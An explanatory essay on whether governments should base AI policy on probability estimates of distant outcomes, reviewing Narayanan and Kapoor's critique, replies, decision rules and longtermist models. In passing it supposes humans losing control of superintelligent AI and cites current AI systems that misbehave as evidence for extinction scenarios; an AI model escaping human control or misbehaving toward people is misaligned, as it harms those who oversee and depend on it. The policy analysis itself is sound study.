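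When forecasters rely on an AI model, other forecasting methods could make its errors harder to see. Forecasters on two separate teams who consult the same model are no longer independent, so reciprocal scoring would reward them for repeating its answers. The teams would agree closely, and their forecasts might pass every consistency check, even if the model was wrong about AI in 2050.

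## Should decisions rest on probabilities of distant AI outcomes?

Governments have to choose AI policies long before anyone can check a forecast for 2050 or 2100. Whether they should use such forecasts is most disputed for existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. They don't object to using the estimates in academic research or private decisions. But they think a government should justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a forecaster's intuition isn't an adequate justification. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would require companies and users to give up real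 benefits because of a speculative risk.

Most risk estimates come from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

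A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the risk depends on future research and on how people govern AI.

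That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found mostly speculation and no quantitative models.

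A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate, because ordinary scores barely penalise exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that Brier scores would need about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

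But that figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true chance below 1%. So we could detect this kind of exaggeration if we had enough rare events, although skill at forecasting those events might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They find the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk less persuasive, and leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

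### The replies

A reader who commented on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether policies should have to be helpful if the risk is high, not just if it is negligible.

Another reply is that people who refuse to state a number still make a judgment about the risk, but leave it unstated. A government that decides against a costly precaution is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which implies around 0.015%.

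This reply shows that governments can't avoid judging how large the risk is, but not that they should adopt a survey's median. Stating a number makes a judgment easier to challenge, but it can also make a guess look like a measurement, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's original complaint.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the same two authors described what they considered the median outcome and didn't try to quantify probabilities. But if they are right about the median, there is an even chance of a more extreme outcome in one direction, and a government also has to consider how bad those outcomes could be.

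In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson argues that governments have often acted on risks they couldn't calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson thinks this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws.

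He also argues that there are useful precedents for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters can break the scenario into parts, look for evidence on each, such as current AI systems that misbehave or the species that humans have driven to extinction, and then multiply the probabilities of the parts. The evidence gives people something specific to argue about, but it doesn't determine the probabilities. For example, we can't infer from the many species people have wiped out whether the chance that AI would do the same to us is 1% or 50%.

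Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. He applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", so the government still needs at least a rough probability. The rule also doesn't clearly favor any policy if the worst case is the same under all of them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could increase the risk of extinction, extinction is the worst case with or without restrictions.

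### Resilience instead of restriction

In their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified. But they want stronger justification for measures that restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, especially if the burden falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm or the government bypasses normal lawmaking.

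Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully, or help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. Better screening would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. They also argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the best models wouldn't gain much time. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, which requires many agencies to work together.

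By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had set out a broader position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they disagree with the reasoning behind most forecasts of explosive progress. They plan to run regular tests that could give early warning. They want a broad range of defences in which resilience is central and alignment is only one part.

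Governments can start on much of this without agreeing on the chance of extinction. But their budgets are limited, and dividing money between hospital software and alignment research involves some view of how likely each danger is.

### When the probability changes the decision

Whether disagreement about a probability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a 100-unit loss. It pays off on average if the chance of the loss is above

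cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the loss) = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 2%

A measure that works equally well but costs 0.1 pays off above 0.2%. The table applies both thresholds to estimates from the 2022 tournament.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected saving | Worth a cost of 1? | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (lower quartile of AI experts) | 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.19 | No | Yes |
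| 1% (upper quartile of superforecasters) | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 1.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 6.00 | Yes | Yes |

The estimates of the median superforecaster and the median AI expert differ by a factor of eight, and only one of them justifies the expensive measure. Both justify the cheap one, so a government could adopt it without deciding which estimate is right.

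The effect of the measure matters as much as the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the measure halves the risk and a 40% chance that it backfires and raises the risk by half. On average, it would then remove only 10% of the risk, which raises the thresholds to 10% for the expensive measure and 1% for the cheap one. Both medians are now below the threshold for the expensive measure, and only the higher median is above the threshold for the cheap one. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions could backfire is therefore a stronger objection to restrictions than their claim that the risk is unknown.

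The calculation also needs to use the risk if the government doesn't adopt the measure. Another reader of their essay illustrated this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Forecasts of AI catastrophe rarely separate the risk with precautions from the risk without them, and a forecaster who says 0.38% may be assuming that governments will take strong precautions.

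The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, made a similar calculation in dollars. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the scenarios he modelled, even with no value placed on future generations. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

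By the same arithmetic, even the superforecasters' lower estimate of 0.38% would justify spending $38,000 per person if the money removed the risk completely, so that estimate isn't a reason to do nothing. But nobody knows how much of the risk a given amount of money would remove.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

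You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know.

Evidence for one claim needn't be evidence against another. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable says Colonel Mustard is the murderer. This gives you 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because you learn nothing if the witness is unreliable.

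Lohn suggests recording each expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether the expert means [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert who means the first claims to know everything relevant, while one who means the second has almost no evidence either way, though the little they have favors no catastrophe by three to one.

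Analysts can also combine experts' views, but the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while a second, independent expert assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and leaves the figure for catastrophe at 0.03. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which raises the figure to 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042.

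| What the rest of the experts' confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

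Both rules treat the experts as independent. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average. He acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may judge the strength of evidence no better than they judge probabilities.

His two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, would still be useful in a hearing or a survey. The answers could show that two experts with very different probabilities disagree mainly about how much is unknown. But a government can't decide what to do from the answers alone. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. The 2% threshold lies between them, so the government still has to decide how to treat the ignorance.

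### Choosing what works in many futures

Robust decision-making starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Its users look for an option that works well under many conditions, rather than the best option for one forecast, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. They typically use a computer model to test each option in many possible futures, find out where it fails, and try to improve it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study by Mangin and colleagues, who applied the method to state support for nuclear programmes in the UK.

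In an invented example, a modest measure costs 0.1 units and removes 30% of the risk of a 100-unit loss. Strict limits cost 1 unit and halve the risk, unless they backfire and raise it by half. The table gives each option's cost plus its expected loss. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same future.

| Possible future | Do nothing | Modest measure | Strict limits |
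|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 0.38% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| The risk is 12% | 12.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| The risk is 3% and strict limits backfire | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Largest regret | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The modest measure is never much worse than the best option, so a government that wants to avoid large regrets would choose it without having to estimate how likely each future is.

But somebody has to choose which futures to include, and that choice can decide the result. If we add a future in which the risk is 50%, the loss there is 35.1 under the modest measure and 26 under strict limits. The modest measure's largest regret rises to 9.1, and strict limits become the better choice. People who worry about AI will want to include that future, and sceptics won't. To settle the argument, they have to discuss whether a 50% risk is likely enough to take seriously, which is again a question about probability.

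The list may also leave out the future that matters most. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the central limitation of current risk analysis is that people can't list the possible catastrophes, partly because they tend to expect only dangers like those of the past. It proposes systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios, then having people estimate their likelihood and damage as an insurance underwriter would. The method could produce a better list, but it depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

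### Forecasts as scenarios with triggers

In a mostly AI-drafted review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether such a war is plausible, would have serious consequences and needs preparation.

The review suggests matching each kind of policy to a different kind of evidence. Safety measures should respond to what models can do in tests before release. Retraining programmes and unemployment benefits can respond to actual job losses, but governments have to build the systems for delivering them years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

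Governments would also agree on events that trigger a review of their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to reconsider any plan that assumed AGI was far away.

The second trigger depends heavily on definitions. By August 2026 Anthropic had passed 50% if we count the code that AI writes, but it was only about halfway to 50% if we count the research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires for similar reasons. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. But if a trigger only starts a discussion, a government that doesn't want to act can prolong it.

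The review also rates how robust different signals are.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for progress, but not sufficient |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and forecasters aren't a neutral sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if methods change |
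| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement between disciplines |

These ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier seems generous. Forecasters read each other's work, so when several surveys and markets shift at once, that may be closer to one signal than several. The low rating for specific dates fits the evidence much better.

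Planning for scenarios has drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and that early regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A terrible enough scenario can be used to defend almost any amount of precaution, so planners still need a rough idea of which scenarios are too unlikely to prepare for.

### Beyond this century

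Some people give much greater weight to existential risk because it could affect everyone who might live in the future. Longtermists believe the effects of our actions on the very distant future should largely determine what we do now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that one prominent longtermist argument implies reducing existential risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. They also think governments don't need the argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

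The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled how our influence on the distant future might fade. Suppose an action makes the world better by one unit a year, but each year an unrelated event might permanently cancel the benefit. If the annual chance of such an event is 1%, the benefit has a 37% chance of lasting a century, and the expected total is about 100 units. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the expected total is about 1,000 units.

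We don't know the real rate, and the expected total depends heavily on the most extreme possibility. Suppose we are 99% sure that the rate is 1% a year, but think there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The first possibility adds about 99 units to the expected total and the second adds 10,000. Tarsney's models also allow for people settling other star systems, which can make the payoffs much larger. He concluded that the case for longtermism looks strong if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some views of the world it relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. We could not check those probabilities against any track record.

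David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues that a high level of existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable to a longtermist. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction in every century, including this one. The expected future is then four centuries long. If we removed this century's risk, it would be only five, because the later risks would remain. If the risk were 1% a century, the expected future would be 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk would make it 100. The gain is one century in both cases.

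The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later century, removing this century's risk adds 2,000 expected centuries. Longtermists who think AI makes this century unusually dangerous therefore also need a reason to expect that the danger will later fall to a very low level and stay there for thousands of years.
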